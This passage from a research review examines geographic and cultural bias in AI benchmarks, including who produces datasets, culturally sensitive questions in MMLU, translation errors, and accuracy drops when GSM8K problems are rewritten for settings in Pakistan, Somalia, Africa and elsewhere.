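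Two audits of benchmarks, as opposed to training data, show that non-Western countries also produce them, particularly China. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, reviewed 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 with benchmarks in languages other than English. China, India, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States together accounted for at least 40% of them. China's share grew from 10.4% to 16.4% and was the only one of the five to grow steadily. Its share is larger in medicine, where *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that 37% of 388 benchmarks came from the United States and 32% from China, based on the first institution listed.

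Almost a third of those medical benchmarks come from the Global South if China is included, but that does little for a hospital in Accra.

### Datasets about a country and datasets from it

*AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,462 datasets described in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research papers on computer processing of language. It separately records the *represented country*, whose people, texts or setting a dataset covers, and the *producer country*, where the makers' institutions are. If a team in Michigan collects Nigerian news articles, Nigeria is the represented country and the United States is the producer.

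The table shows how many datasets are about each of six countries, and what share of those datasets had at least one creator at an institution in that country.

| Country | Datasets about it | Share with a maker working there |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 620 | 60% |
| China | 364 | 75% |
| India | 227 | 54% |
| Brazil | 70 | 39% |
| Egypt | 55 | 11% |
| Nigeria | 37 | 22% |

Eight of the 37 datasets about Nigeria (22%) and six of the 55 about Egypt (11%) involved a local institution. Institutions elsewhere made the rest. For 39 of the 62 countries with enough data to compare, most of the datasets about them involved no local institution. Another 39 countries, out of 197, had no dataset that clearly represented them. Research capacity is probably part of the reason, since countries with more universities tended to have more datasets (a correlation of 0.65).

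All these figures depend on the minority of papers that say what country their data represents. Nwatu and colleagues found direct evidence of a country for only 18.2% of the datasets. English appears in 71% of the datasets with no clear country, compared with 50% of those with one. Many of the unlabelled English datasets are probably American, because researchers are less likely to name a country they regard as the default. If so, the atlas understates how dominant the United States is.

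Affiliation is also a poor guide to nationality. Fifteen of the 20 authors of *AtlasNLP* were at the University of Michigan, one at Addis Ababa University and one at Carnegie Mellon University's campus in Rwanda. By its own rule, the atlas is a product of the United States, Ethiopia and Rwanda, but not of Nigeria or Peru, where some of its compilers come from. Longpre and colleagues' rule would probably remove Rwanda too, because Carnegie Mellon is based in Pittsburgh. A Nigerian chemist in Michigan who writes questions from memory of the WASSCE would count as American under both rules.

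Nwatu and colleagues acknowledge this and say they do not mean to favour locally made datasets. A team abroad may include people who grew up in the country or may work closely with schools there. Institutions still matter because a university in Lagos, for example, can update a benchmark when the syllabus changes and ask local examiners which answers they accept.

The atlas covers every kind of language task, including translation and opinion detection, and most of its datasets have nothing to do with school science. It also leaves out work published outside the ACL Anthology, such as MMLU and MATH, which both appeared at machine-learning conferences. The figures for Nigeria and Egypt therefore describe language technology research in general. They suggest who would be likely to build an African science benchmark, but they are not a count of such benchmarks.

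### The Colombian questions in SimpleQA

SimpleQA shows how badly a count of countries can mislead, although it tests general facts rather than science or maths. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, lists history, art, geography and television among its topics. About a fifth of the questions fall under science and technology.

Zahra and colleagues found that 362 of the benchmark's 4,326 questions (8.4%) referred to the Global South. More than a third of those, 128, were about Colombia. A single contributor wrote 117 of the Colombian questions, all about founding dates, such as that of Sonsón in Antioquia. Without the Colombian questions, the Global South's share drops to 5.41%.

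The cluster could also change the order of two closely matched models. It makes up 2.7% of the test, so a model that knew all 117 dates would score 2.7 percentage points higher than an otherwise equal model that knew none. Researchers had already noticed similar problems in the full set, which contained wrong answers and repeated material and leaned towards certain topics. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) replaced it with 1,000 filtered and corrected questions.

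Zahra and colleagues also graded every question with a rubric based on culturally responsive evaluation, a tradition in evaluation research concerned with whose knowledge and values an assessment reflects. The rubric has six parts, each scored from 0 to 2, and a higher total means a less culturally responsive question. SimpleQA averaged 1.78 out of 12. More than half of that average comes from one part, which covers whether people can check the answer without English-language written sources. All 4,326 questions scored 1 on that part.

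These grades reflect the commitments of the people who designed the rubric. A question loses marks if it allows only one answer, or if its answer can be settled only from written archives. Under the first standard, the Kumasi teacher's question about a body starting from rest loses marks because its only answer is 2 m/s², and so would nearly every question on a WASSCE maths paper. One of the worst grades in SimpleQA, a 6, went to a question about when a university in Lagos completed its Ajah campus. Adding more questions like it would increase Nigeria's share of the test but worsen the test's average grade.

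Zahra and colleagues acknowledge that a different rubric would produce different findings. They also wrote 50 questions, on subjects such as oral traditions and non-Western mathematics, that averaged 0.64 on the rubric. Since the same team wrote the rubric and the questions, this mainly shows that it is possible to write questions that score well on it.

Two people also independently graded a sample of 52 questions, and they hardly agreed on some parts of the rubric. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Alpha was −0.40 on whether a question leaves out the Global South or presents it through a colonial lens, even after the raters had discussed their disagreements. The rubric grades are therefore weak evidence. The count of Colombian questions does not depend on them, and anyone can repeat it by downloading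 SimpleQA and searching for "Colombia".

### From counts to scores

A benchmark's overall score is an average of a model's scores on material from different regions, weighted by how much of the test each region takes up. If region *r* supplies a share *w* of the questions and the model scores *s* on them, then

overall score = sum over all regions of (*w* × *s*).

A content audit estimates *w* but not *s*, so it cannot show by itself that a model is worse at African material or that a more balanced test would lower its score.

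If 78% of a test's questions were North American, a model that got 80% of those right and 50% of the others would score 0.78 × 80 + 0.22 × 50, or 73.4%. If only half of the questions were North American, the same model would score 65%. The imbalance would not change the score of a model that got 80% of both groups right.

*ListQA* (2026) tests whether models can list facts drawn from Wikipedia, and 78% of its material concerns North America. Models did worst on African and Asian material, so this weighting probably hides a real weakness. They did at least as well on South American material as on North American and European material, so the divide was not simply between North and South. Models may have been trained on less text about Africa, as *ListQA* suggests, but the African lists may also be longer or more obscure.

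Regional gaps are easiest to expect on fact tests, because a model can only recall a fact it has read. The same may be true of parts of MMLU. Zahra and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that 84.9% of MMLU's geographic questions focus on North America or Europe. In arithmetic problems, such as the trotro problem, the setting may hardly change the score.

A count is most informative when a region's share is zero. None of the twelve standard tests draws on an African school syllabus, so their scores don't directly measure how well a model handles one. To find out whether the setting of a maths problem matters, researchers have to change the names and places, keep the calculation the same, and see whether models make more mistakes.

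## MMLU in translation: the Global MMLU study and what followed

Translation made MMLU a worldwide benchmark. In 2023 researchers used ChatGPT to translate its English questions into 26 languages, and this became the most widely used translated version. OpenAI later released MMMLU, a version in 14 languages that it said was translated by professionals. AfriMMLU covers part of the test in African languages. Developers now report scores on such versions as evidence that a model works well in languages such as Hindi or Swahili.

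A translated benchmark is useful for comparing a model's performance across languages because the questions are the same in each one. If a model scores 80% in English and 60% in Yoruba, the 20-point difference is probably due to the language. But translation leaves the content just as American, so a Yoruba MMLU still has questions on American history, law and accounting.

### The 28% and the 84.9%

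In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the test depends on knowledge of a particular place or culture. They drew 50 questions at random from each of the 57 subjects, 2,850 in all. A group of 200 professional and volunteer annotators read the questions in the original English and judged whether a correct answer required cultural knowledge (of customs, religion or art, for example), geographic knowledge, or knowledge of a regional dialect of English. At least three annotators judged each question. A question was tagged with a type of knowledge if at least half of them said it was required, and any question with at least one tag counts as culturally sensitive.

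A question about voting behaviour in the United States requires geographic knowledge. Another, about the opportunity costs of a "Mom & Pop"-owned business, tests ordinary economics but was tagged for dialect because the reader has to know that "Mom & Pop" means a small family firm.

By this definition, 792 of the 2,850 questions (27.8%) are culturally sensitive. In the abstract of the 2024 preprint, 28% of questions require "culturally sensitive knowledge". In the version that Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) published through the Association for Computational Linguistics, the 28% require "Western-centric knowledge". The earlier wording fits the definition better, since a question about Hindu ritual would also count towards the 28%. Still, 86.5% of the culture tags were Western, while 4.0% were South Asian and 1.1% (about four questions) were African.

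The 28% also gives every subject equal weight, because each supplied 50 questions regardless of its size. Professional law, one of the more culturally sensitive subjects, has more than 1,500 of the full test's roughly 14,000 questions. The share of culturally sensitive questions in the full test is therefore probably higher than 28%.

The 84.9% that Zahra and colleagues cite is a share of a smaller set of questions. About 530 of the 792 questions needed geographic knowledge, alone or with other knowledge. Of those with a single region tag, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe, for a total of 84.9%. That is at most about 450 questions, or 16% of the sample, and most MMLU questions don't depend on any region.

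### The science and maths questions

The culturally sensitive questions are very unevenly spread across subjects.

| Subject group | Questions sampled | Culturally sensitive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, technology, engineering and maths | 950 | 23 | 2.4% |
| Medicine | 350 | 19 | 5.4% |
| Business | 200 | 36 | 18.0% |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 | 34.7% |
| General knowledge | 100 | 64 | 64.0% |
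| Humanities | 650 | 442 | 68.0% |
| All | 2,850 | 792 | 27.8% |

(The text of both versions gives 30 culturally sensitive questions in science and maths, or about 3.2%. The 23 in the preprint's table is more likely to be right, because the groups add up to 792 only with that number.)

In the sample, eight of the 19 science and maths subjects, including college physics, high-school biology and abstract algebra, had no culturally sensitive questions. All 50 questions from Moral Scenarios were culturally sensitive because the instructions ask about moral standards in the US.

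Only 23 of the 950 questions were labelled sensitive, which is strong evidence against one version of the claim that Western origins skew science scores. A model that knows nothing about the United States and guesses among the four options on those 23 questions would still get about a quarter of them right. Its overall score would be less than two percentage points below that of a model that answered all 23 correctly and did equally well on the rest. The low share is more convincing because even a tie among the annotators was enough for a question to be labelled sensitive.

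But the annotators judged only what a reader must know to answer MMLU's questions. They did not ask whether the questions cover what pupils study in Ghana, and they could not label a WASSCE topic that MMLU leaves out. A test that requires no knowledge of American culture can still follow an American syllabus. The low share suggests that MMLU's science scores fairly measure the science in MMLU, but it does not show how well they predict scores on another country's exams.

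### How far the rankings moved

Singh and colleagues also released a version of MMLU in 42 languages, including English, and tested 14 models on it, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each language, they ranked the models on the full labelled sample, then separately on its 792 culturally sensitive questions and its other 2,058 questions. Compared with the full-sample ranking, an average of 5.7 models per language changed rank on the sensitive questions, moving a total of 7.3 places. On the other questions, an average of 3.4 models changed rank, moving a total of 3.7 places.

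The 14 models moved an average of about half a place each on the sensitive questions and a quarter of a place on the others. The published version describes the totals across all models as average shifts of 7.3 and 3.7 positions, which can be misread as shifts per model.

Culture is only one possible cause of the difference. The 2,058 other questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them is almost bound to resemble the ranking on the full sample. The sensitive set is smaller, so chance affects its ranking more. Humanities also make up 56% of the sensitive questions but 10% of the others, while science and maths make up 3% of the sensitive questions and 45% of the others. A model that was good at philosophy and bad at algebra would therefore rank higher on the sensitive questions, even if it knew very little about America.

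The mix of subjects probably also explains why models did better on the sensitive questions. The large open models averaged 66.8% on them and 61.6% on the others. Singh and colleagues made a smaller version, Global MMLU Lite, with 200 questions of each type per language and a similar mix of subjects in both halves. On this version the models did worse on the sensitive questions, as one would expect if requiring cultural knowledge made a question harder.

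Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison of rankings in *Gold vs. Translation*, using 29 models and equal numbers of culturally sensitive and other questions, usually 741 of each. In English and in five translations, the two rankings ordered at least 95% of model pairs the same way. The models ranged from under half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to 123 billion, so many of the pairs were easy to order. Even so, the cultural sensitivity of questions seems to have only a small effect on how models rank on MMLU.

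### Points lost to bad translation

A model that knows the material can also lose points because the translated question no longer makes sense. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) collects examples from MMLU. A Slovenian translation words two answer options identically. A French one puts the years 600 to 1450 before the common era. A Danish translation of a law question starts with 200 acres of land and later changes this to 200 hectares, about two and a half times as much.

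Translation errors can also raise scores. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) shows that translating a question separately from its answer options can give away the answer, because in many languages only one option will agree with the question's grammatical gender. It also documents systematic errors in Global MMLU's translations.

The quality of the translations varies a great deal between languages. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) judged less than 10% of a sample of Icelandic MMLU questions to be valid, though the sample was small and the judges' agreement was doubtful. Even MMMLU, OpenAI's professional translation, is open to question. For *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), Hindi speakers compared 50 MMMLU questions with two newer versions by a language model, without knowing which was which. They thought the MMMLU version looked like old machine translation, and the two newer versions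 together won 83% of the votes.

Of the nine sub-Saharan languages in Global MMLU, only Swahili and Yoruba have a full human translation, which comes from MMMLU. Volunteers corrected part of the Amharic version, while the Hausa, Igbo, Malagasy, Nyanja, Shona and Somali versions are unedited output from Google Translate. Singh and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly better on machine translations of the culturally sensitive questions into Yoruba than on human translations. They suggest that the models had learned much of their Yoruba from machine-translated text. If so, a machine-translated test could overstate how well a model understands what Yoruba speakers write.

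The losses can be small in science. *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI* (2025) used 19 questions from a well-known test of basic mechanics, all of which two OpenAI models had answered correctly five times out of five in English. After translation into 53 languages and back into English, 17 of 1,007 answers counted as wrong, or 1.7%. In maths, some apparent translation problems come from the English originals. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined MGSM, a set of GSM8K problems in several languages, and reworded 22 of the English problems (8.8%), mostly because they were ambiguous. One asked for a duration without saying that the answer should be in minutes.

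### Native tests and human preference

If translation keeps the American content and adds errors, a native benchmark ought to be a better guide to how well a model serves local people. Wu and colleagues tested this in their review of multilingual benchmarks. They ranked 30 models on translated benchmarks in five languages and compared the results with rankings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers.

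In Chinese, the rank correlation with the Arena was 0.47 for machine-translated MMLU, 0.49 for Global MMLU, and 0.68 for CMMLU, a native benchmark built from Chinese exams. Wu and colleagues concluded that localised benchmarks are crucial.

The comparison involves one native test in one language. With 30 models, a rough 95% interval for the correlation of 0.68 runs from 0.43 to 0.84, and for 0.47 from 0.14 to 0.71. The same models took both tests, so the difference is more certain than the overlap between these intervals makes it look, but the comparison still needs repeating elsewhere.

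In science, however, translated ARC had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 with the Arena rankings across the five languages, and in maths, MGSM had correlations of 0.71 to 0.86. In Chinese, ARC's correlation was 0.82, so questions from Massachusetts and New York school tests matched the votes more closely than questions from Chinese exams did.

Wu and colleagues think reasoning depends little on language and translates well. It is also possible that ARC and MGSM are simply good at separating strong models from weak ones. In a sample of requests from Chatbot Arena and a similar collection, only 3% to 7% were about maths, while 30% to 45% were writing tasks, so people were mostly not voting on the skills that MGSM tests.

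### Local questions in 31 languages

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) compared local and translated questions directly. For each of 31 languages, native speakers wrote 500 questions based on popular Wikipedia articles about local topics, such as a singer unknown outside Sweden. Translators then put the English questions into the other 30 languages. Researchers could therefore compare a model's score on the Swedish questions with its score on English questions translated into Swedish.

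GPT-4o's two scores differed by as much as 22 percentage points in one language, and by up to 14 points in the opposite direction in others. But the differences nearly cancelled out when averaged over all the languages, and the models' overall ranking was the same on local and translated questions. Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that translated data may be good enough for comparing models, but not for judging how well a model does in a particular language.

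Some of the 22 points may reflect differences in difficulty between the question sets. Different people wrote each set on different topics, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that Tagalog ranked as the second easiest language because its questions were simpler. The benchmark also tests general knowledge, where local questions should matter most, so its gaps are a poor estimate of those in physics or algebra.

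Hupkes and Bogoychev tested models on both human and Google Translate versions of the questions, which gives an estimate of how much machine translation lowers scores. Every model's average score was lower on the machine translations, by 0.4 to 5.8 points. In individual languages the drop was as large as 22 points, about the same as the biggest gap between local and translated content. A low score on a machine-translated test could therefore come from the machine translation or from the content of the questions.

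### Controlling for general strength

Thellmann and colleagues object that Wu and colleagues did not control for models' general strength. Strong models tend to do well on everything, so any two tests will correlate to some extent. General strength should raise both correlations, so it doesn't by itself explain why CMMLU did better than translated MMLU. But CMMLU may have been the better measure of general strength, perhaps because it contained no translation errors. In that case, its advantage would be weak evidence for the value of local content.

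Their own study tests whether a translated MMLU score can stand in for a score on a native test. They ran 29 models on MMLU questions translated with the DeepL service into Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian, and on seven sets of questions originally written in those languages. Two of the native sets come mainly from exams and include a good deal of science. Skolprov has 545 questions from Swedish admission and licensing exams, including 125 in maths and physics and 340 for doctors, dentists, audiologists and pharmacists. Exam-ET has 1,614 questions from Estonian school exams, including 448 in biology, chemistry and physics. The other five are a Norwegian broadcaster's quiz, the Danish tests for citizenship and residence, a set of facts about Sweden, and the Estonian and Lithuanian parts of INCLUDE, a collection of local exams.

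They first compared rankings, using a measure called Kendall's tau. It is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and 0 when they agree on only half the pairs. They then used regression to deal with general strength. For each native test, a baseline equation predicted the models' scores from two things:

native score = *a* + *b* × log(number of parameters) + *c* × reading score

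The reading score came from Belebele, a reading-comprehension test in the same language. A second equation added the translated MMLU score. If the second equation predicted the native scores significantly better than the first, the translated test contained useful information beyond the model's size and its command of the language.

Thellmann and colleagues called the evidence robust if it also held when they randomly resampled the models and when they removed each of 17 model families in turn. The last two columns of the table show how much more of the variation in native scores the second equation explained, and how the study classified the result.

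| Native test | Culturally sensitive questions | Kendall's tau | Extra variation explained | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Sweden) | 14% | 0.89 | 12.8 points | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuania) | 69% | 0.87 | 7.6 points | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz (Norway) | 86% | 0.85 | 4.1 points | Robust |
| Exam-ET (Estonia) | 45% | 0.88 | 2.4 points | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Estonia) | 17% | 0.72 | 5.9 points | Marginal |
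| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 95% | 0.82 | 0.9 points | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 98% | 0.51 | 3.5 points | None |

Translated MMLU was the best predictor for Skolprov. The same five models scored highest on both tests, and adding the MMLU score raised the explained variation from 85.6% to 98.4%. For Exam-ET, the baseline already explained 95.4%, which left little room for improvement, but the MMLU score accounted for more than half of the remaining variation.

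It was least useful for SwedishFacts, which asks about Swedish people and events. The baseline explained only 35.3% of the variation there, and the improvement from adding MMLU could easily have been chance (p = 0.24). SwedishFacts is also the only one of the seven without multiple-choice answers, so its format may partly explain this.

The share of culturally sensitive questions in a native test does not fully explain how well translated MMLU predicts its scores. Translated MMLU predicted scores on the Norwegian quiz well, even though the quiz is full of Norwegian culture. Its predictions were weaker for the Estonian part of INCLUDE, which has few sensitive questions, possibly because that part has only 224 questions. GPT-5.2 labelled most of the native questions, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 90.6% of a sample of 500. Thellmann and colleagues think the strength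 of the prediction depends on how far the native test covers the same knowledge as MMLU. Skolprov and Exam-ET fit this explanation, but seven pairings are too few to establish it.

Size and reading comprehension are crude measures of general strength, since a new small model can outperform an old large one. Thellmann and colleagues therefore added each model's score on the English MMLU as a third control. The translated score still significantly improved the prediction for six of the seven tests, all except SwedishFacts. This makes it less likely that general strength, or familiarity with MMLU's content, explains the whole result.

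For science and maths, the best-controlled of these studies gives some support to translated American tests, which seem to rank models in roughly the same order as a Swedish or Estonian exam would. That could help a school choose between two models, but a correlation doesn't show how many questions either model would get right, which a head teacher would also need to know before using one for marking.

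All five countries are also in northern Europe, so the result may not hold for Ghana. Researchers could test this by replacing Skolprov with WASSCE science and maths papers. Since these papers are in English, researchers could use the original MMLU and avoid translation errors.

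## GSM8K rewritten for Pakistan, Somalia, Kenya and other countries

MMLU differs from a Swedish or Estonian exam in its questions as well as its country. To test the effect of a local setting alone, researchers have rewritten the word problems in GSM8K, keeping the arithmetic but replacing the American names, foods, places and currencies with local ones. The answer stays the same, so if a model gets the original right and the rewritten version wrong, the cause is either the new wording or chance.

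Translated maths tests, such as AfriMGSM for African languages, usually keep the English names and currencies, as Azime, Belay and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging the Culture Gap*. The rewritten tests change the names and settings but stay in English, apart from some local words. Neither translation nor rewriting changes the source curriculum.

### How chocolate bars became Sai bhaji

Karim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Cultural Translation*, rewrote GSM8K for Pakistan, Somalia, Haiti, Suriname, Solomon Islands and Moldova. They chose Pakistan because they knew it first-hand. They looked on each of the other inhabited continents for a poor country with low human development and a distinct language or culture.

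The researchers began with the 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test set and marked the cultural items in 200 of them by hand. They then gave GPT-4o seven worked examples and had it mark every name, food, place, currency and similar item in the full set. It found none in 121 questions, which left 1,198 to rewrite. The items fell into 54 types. People's names appeared in 87% of the questions, currency signs in 32% and foods in 11%, while most of the other types appeared in less than 5%.

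Two of the researchers checked GPT-4o's initial marking of 130 questions. One judged it fully correct for 74% of them, and the other for 79%. The team then went through the full set several times, using both GPT-4o and human inspection, to correct the errors.

They also compiled a dictionary for each country from web searches, Wikipedia and local websites. A script replaced each marked item with a dictionary entry of the same type, used the same entry wherever the item reappeared in the question, and left all numbers unchanged.

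In one of the original questions, Lisa and Peter sell chocolate bars door to door. Lisa sells three and a half boxes, Peter sells four and a half, and together they sell 64 bars. The task is to find how many bars are in a box. They sold 3.5 + 4.5 = 8 boxes, so each box holds 64 / 8 = 8 bars.

In the Pakistani version, Momna Janjua and Yusra Shah sell "Sai bhaji" door to door, and the question asks how many Sai bhaji are in a box. The answer is still 64 / (3.5 + 4.5) = 8. But Sai bhaji is a cooked spinach and lentil dish from Sindh, in southern Pakistan. It is served by the spoonful, so people in Karachi wouldn't talk about selling 64 of them. The dictionary listed it as a food, and the script couldn't check whether the food came in pieces. A teacher in Karachi would probably have picked a food sold by the piece, such as samosas.

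### How far accuracy fell

Karim and colleagues tested 14 models on the original questions and all six rewritten versions. Each model attempted every question three times, and the question counted as correct only if all three answers were right. This rule can turn a gap of one percentage point into a gap of nearly three. If attempts are independent, a model with a 98% chance of success on each would get all three right about 94% of the time, compared with about 91% for a model with a 97% chance.

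To judge whether a drop could be due to chance, the researchers used McNemar's test, which is based only on the questions where a model's result changed. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, got 185 questions right in the original but wrong in the Somali version, and 114 wrong in the original but right in the Somali version. That is a net loss of 71 of the 1,198 questions, or 5.9%. If the setting made no difference, the 299 changes should split roughly evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 20,000 times. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the split was 24 to 14, which could well be due to chance.

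The table gives each model's drop in percentage points, averaged over the six countries. The last column counts the versions on which the drop was statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Score on original | Average drop | Largest drop | Significant drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 0.7 | 1.1 (Pakistan) | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94% | 2.3 | 2.9 (Pakistan) | 6 of 6 |
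| GPT-4o | 93% | 1.3 | 2.0 (Pakistan) | 3 of 6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92% | 2.2 | 3.0 (Solomon Islands) | 5 of 6 |
| Mistral Large | 92% | 3.2 | 4.6 (Somalia) | 6 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 3.2 | 3.8 (Moldova) | 6 of 6 |
| Phi-4 | 91% | 2.0 | 3.1 (Somalia) | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 91% | 1.8 | 2.7 (Pakistan) | 3 of 6 |
| Mistral Saba | 87% | 0.8 | 1.3 (Moldova) | 0 of 6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 86% | 2.5 | 3.2 (Suriname) | 6 of 6 |
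| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 83% | 2.1 | 2.8 (Haiti) | 3 of 6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82% | 1.7 | 2.1 (Somalia, Suriname) | 2 of 6 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 77% | 2.8 | 6.3 (Solomon Islands) | 1 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 4.5 | 5.9 (Somalia) | 6 of 6 |

Every model did worse on every rewritten version. The average drop was 2.2 percentage points, or about 27 questions out of 1,198, and 51 of the 84 drops were significant. Each model's six drops are not independent, though, because they are all measured from the same score on the original questions. If a model scored high on the original by luck, all six of its drops would look too large.

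The paper's abstract reports drops from 0.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures are extremes from single countries (Haiti for Claude and Somalia for Llama), so they exaggerate the usual difference between the two models. The range also omits the study's largest drop, 6.3 points for Phi-3 Medium on the Solomon Islands version.

### Mistral Saba and the Pakistani version

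The French company Mistral trained its Saba model on text from the Middle East and South Asia. On the Pakistani version of GSM8K, Saba lost 0.25 points, while the company's larger general model, Mistral Large, lost 4.2. Karim and colleagues suggest that familiarity with a culture can improve a model's maths.

Saba's resilience may have little to do with its training on South Asian text. That training should have helped it more on Pakistani questions than on questions from other regions, but Saba was steady almost everywhere. On the Haitian version, it lost only 0.33 points, a difference of one question.

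Saba, the regional model, also scored slightly lower on the Pakistani questions than on the originals. It got 87%, while Mistral Large got 88% even after its own drop. On these results, a school in Lahore would have no reason to choose Saba over Mistral Large.

### A version for Kenya, Tanzania, Morocco and Nigeria

*Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free* (Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) presents five versions of each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, for Africa, India, China, Korea and Japan. The African version mixes items from Kenya, Tanzania, Morocco and Nigeria. Gemini 1.5 Flash marked the items to replace and GPT-4o mini chose the replacements.

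Three male computer science graduate students of Indian origin then checked the results. They could confirm that the numbers were unchanged and the sentences made sense, but they were less able to judge whether a Tanzanian child would find a question natural.

Tomar and colleagues tested six open-weight models with five prompt styles. Some prompts asked only for the answer and others for step-by-step reasoning, with or without a worked example. Averaged over the five styles, Llama 3.1 8B scored 13 points lower on the African version than on the original, the largest drop in the study. Gemma 3 27B scored slightly higher on the African version.

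Neither average is a good summary. Most of Llama's drop comes from the prompt with a worked example and step-by-step reasoning, where its score fell from 77% to 33%. With the same prompt, it scored between 73% and 74% on the other four rewritten versions. It is hard to see why African names would more than halve a model's accuracy under one prompt and make no difference under another, so the drop looks like a technical fault, such as answers in a format the scoring program could not read. Without that prompt, Llama's average drop on the African version is 5 points.

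Gemma's apparent gain was similarly inconsistent across prompts. On the African version, it scored about 2 points lower with three of the prompts, and 5 and 6 points higher with the other two. On the Indian version, it lost 11 points on average, mostly because its score with the simplest prompt fell from 93% to 57%. Tomar and colleagues nevertheless describe Gemma as robust to cultural variation.

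The median is less sensitive to these odd results. Across all 30 combinations of model and prompt, the median drop on the African version was 1.7 points, and 22 of the 30 scores were lower than on the original. Qwen 2.5 72B, whose scores were among the steadiest, lost about 2 points with four of the five prompts. These figures are close to the average drop of 2.2 points in Karim and colleagues' study, which used different countries, mostly different models and a stricter scoring rule, so about 2 points seems a better estimate of the effect than 13.

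### Unfamiliar cultures or awkward questions

The two-point drop shows that the rewritten questions were slightly harder for these models. Unfamiliarity with the cultures may not be the reason, because the rewriting also made some questions strange or changed what they meant.

In one original problem, Tom gives his wife an anniversary trip. Plane tickets cost $5,000 each, and they stay three days in a hotel that normally costs $1,500 a day but is charging 20% more. The expected answer is 2 × 5,000 + 3 × 1,800 = $15,400, because readers assume that Tom goes too. In the Solomon Islands version, Mary gives a Christmas trip to her "tambu man" (defined in the question as her father-in-law). GPT-4o counted only one ticket and answered 10,400 Solomon Islands dollars.

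Karim and colleagues count this as a failure to understand family relationships outside the West. But an American who read about a woman sending her father-in-law on holiday might also assume that only he was travelling. The words "each" and "they" suggest more than one traveller, so the expected answer is still the better one, but it is much less obvious than it was for a married couple. The replacement changed the relationship as well as the culture, so a fairer version would have used the local word for "wife".

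Currency caused other problems. One question asks for the cost of filling a pool of 120 cubic feet at "$.1" per cubic foot, or $12. The Haitian version gives the price as "HTG .1", using the code for the Haitian gourde. GPT-4o read this as 1 gourde and answered 120. Karim and colleagues point out that Haitians rarely use decimals with the gourde, so the model may have learned to read gourde amounts as whole numbers. Or it may have read the decimal point as punctuation after an abbreviation. Retesting the model with "0.1 gourdes" would show which explanation is right.

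The script also changed the currency of prices without converting the amounts. Something that cost $2 in the original costs 2 rupees in the Pakistani version, less than one American cent. The arithmetic is unaffected, but a Pakistani pupil would find the price absurd.

Other changes mixed languages. A question about the total number of legs on 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds in a pet shop has the answer 48. The Somali version replaced the animals with "maroodi", "shabeel" and "gorgor", the Somali words for elephant, leopard and a large bird of prey. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took "gorgor" to mean giraffe, gave all ten of them four legs and answered 68. This error shows a gap in its knowledge of Somali vocabulary. A Somali pupil taking a maths test in English would expect to read "bird", and would not expect a pet shop to have elephants.

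Some sentences were clumsy even without local words. In a Moldovan question about household chores, the script replaced Amalia with "Aleksandr" but left the pronoun "her". It also dropped the possessive, producing "Aleksandr work was to mow the lawn".

Karim and colleagues used a language model to help sort 18,887 errors into types, and checked 50 by hand. Reasoning errors made up 54.7% and calculation errors 34.5%, while mistakes about family relationships and currency together made up only 8.5%. These shares are only a rough guide to how much such mistakes matter, because the total includes errors on the original GSM8K, and many of the errors on the rewritten versions would have happened anyway. The increase in errors from the original to the average rewritten version is more informative.

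| Type of error, all 14 models | Original | Average rewritten version | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1,362 | 1,495 | 133 |
| Unit or currency | 0 | 124 | 124 |
| Family relationship | 65 | 131 | 66 |
| Misread problem | 0 | 49 | 49 |
| Calculation | 890 | 938 | 48 |
| Other or unclear | 0 | 24 | 24 |

By this measure, currency and family relationships account for about 43% of the extra errors. If so, a few kinds of replacement cause much of the drop, and writing prices clearly and leaving the word "wife" unchanged could reduce it. People's names appear in most of the questions but don't seem to be a particular source of error, since questions with names or family roles made up 91% of the set and 89% of the errors.

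These counts are only approximate. A labelling model is unlikely to attribute an error to currency when the question is in dollars, which may be why it found no currency errors in the original questions. Llama 3.1 70B is also listed with 3,276 errors, close to the 3,272 for the much weaker 8B model, although the larger model's accuracy implies fewer than 1,000. Someone may have counted the smaller model's errors twice.

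Two results also count against awkward wording as the main cause. Karim and colleagues knew Pakistan best, so the Pakistani version should have had the fewest awkward questions, yet its average drop of 2.45 points was almost the largest. Likewise, Tomar and colleagues' annotators could judge the Indian version best, yet Gemma 3 27B did worst on it. But "Sai bhaji" shows that knowing a country doesn't prevent mistakes when a script makes the substitutions.

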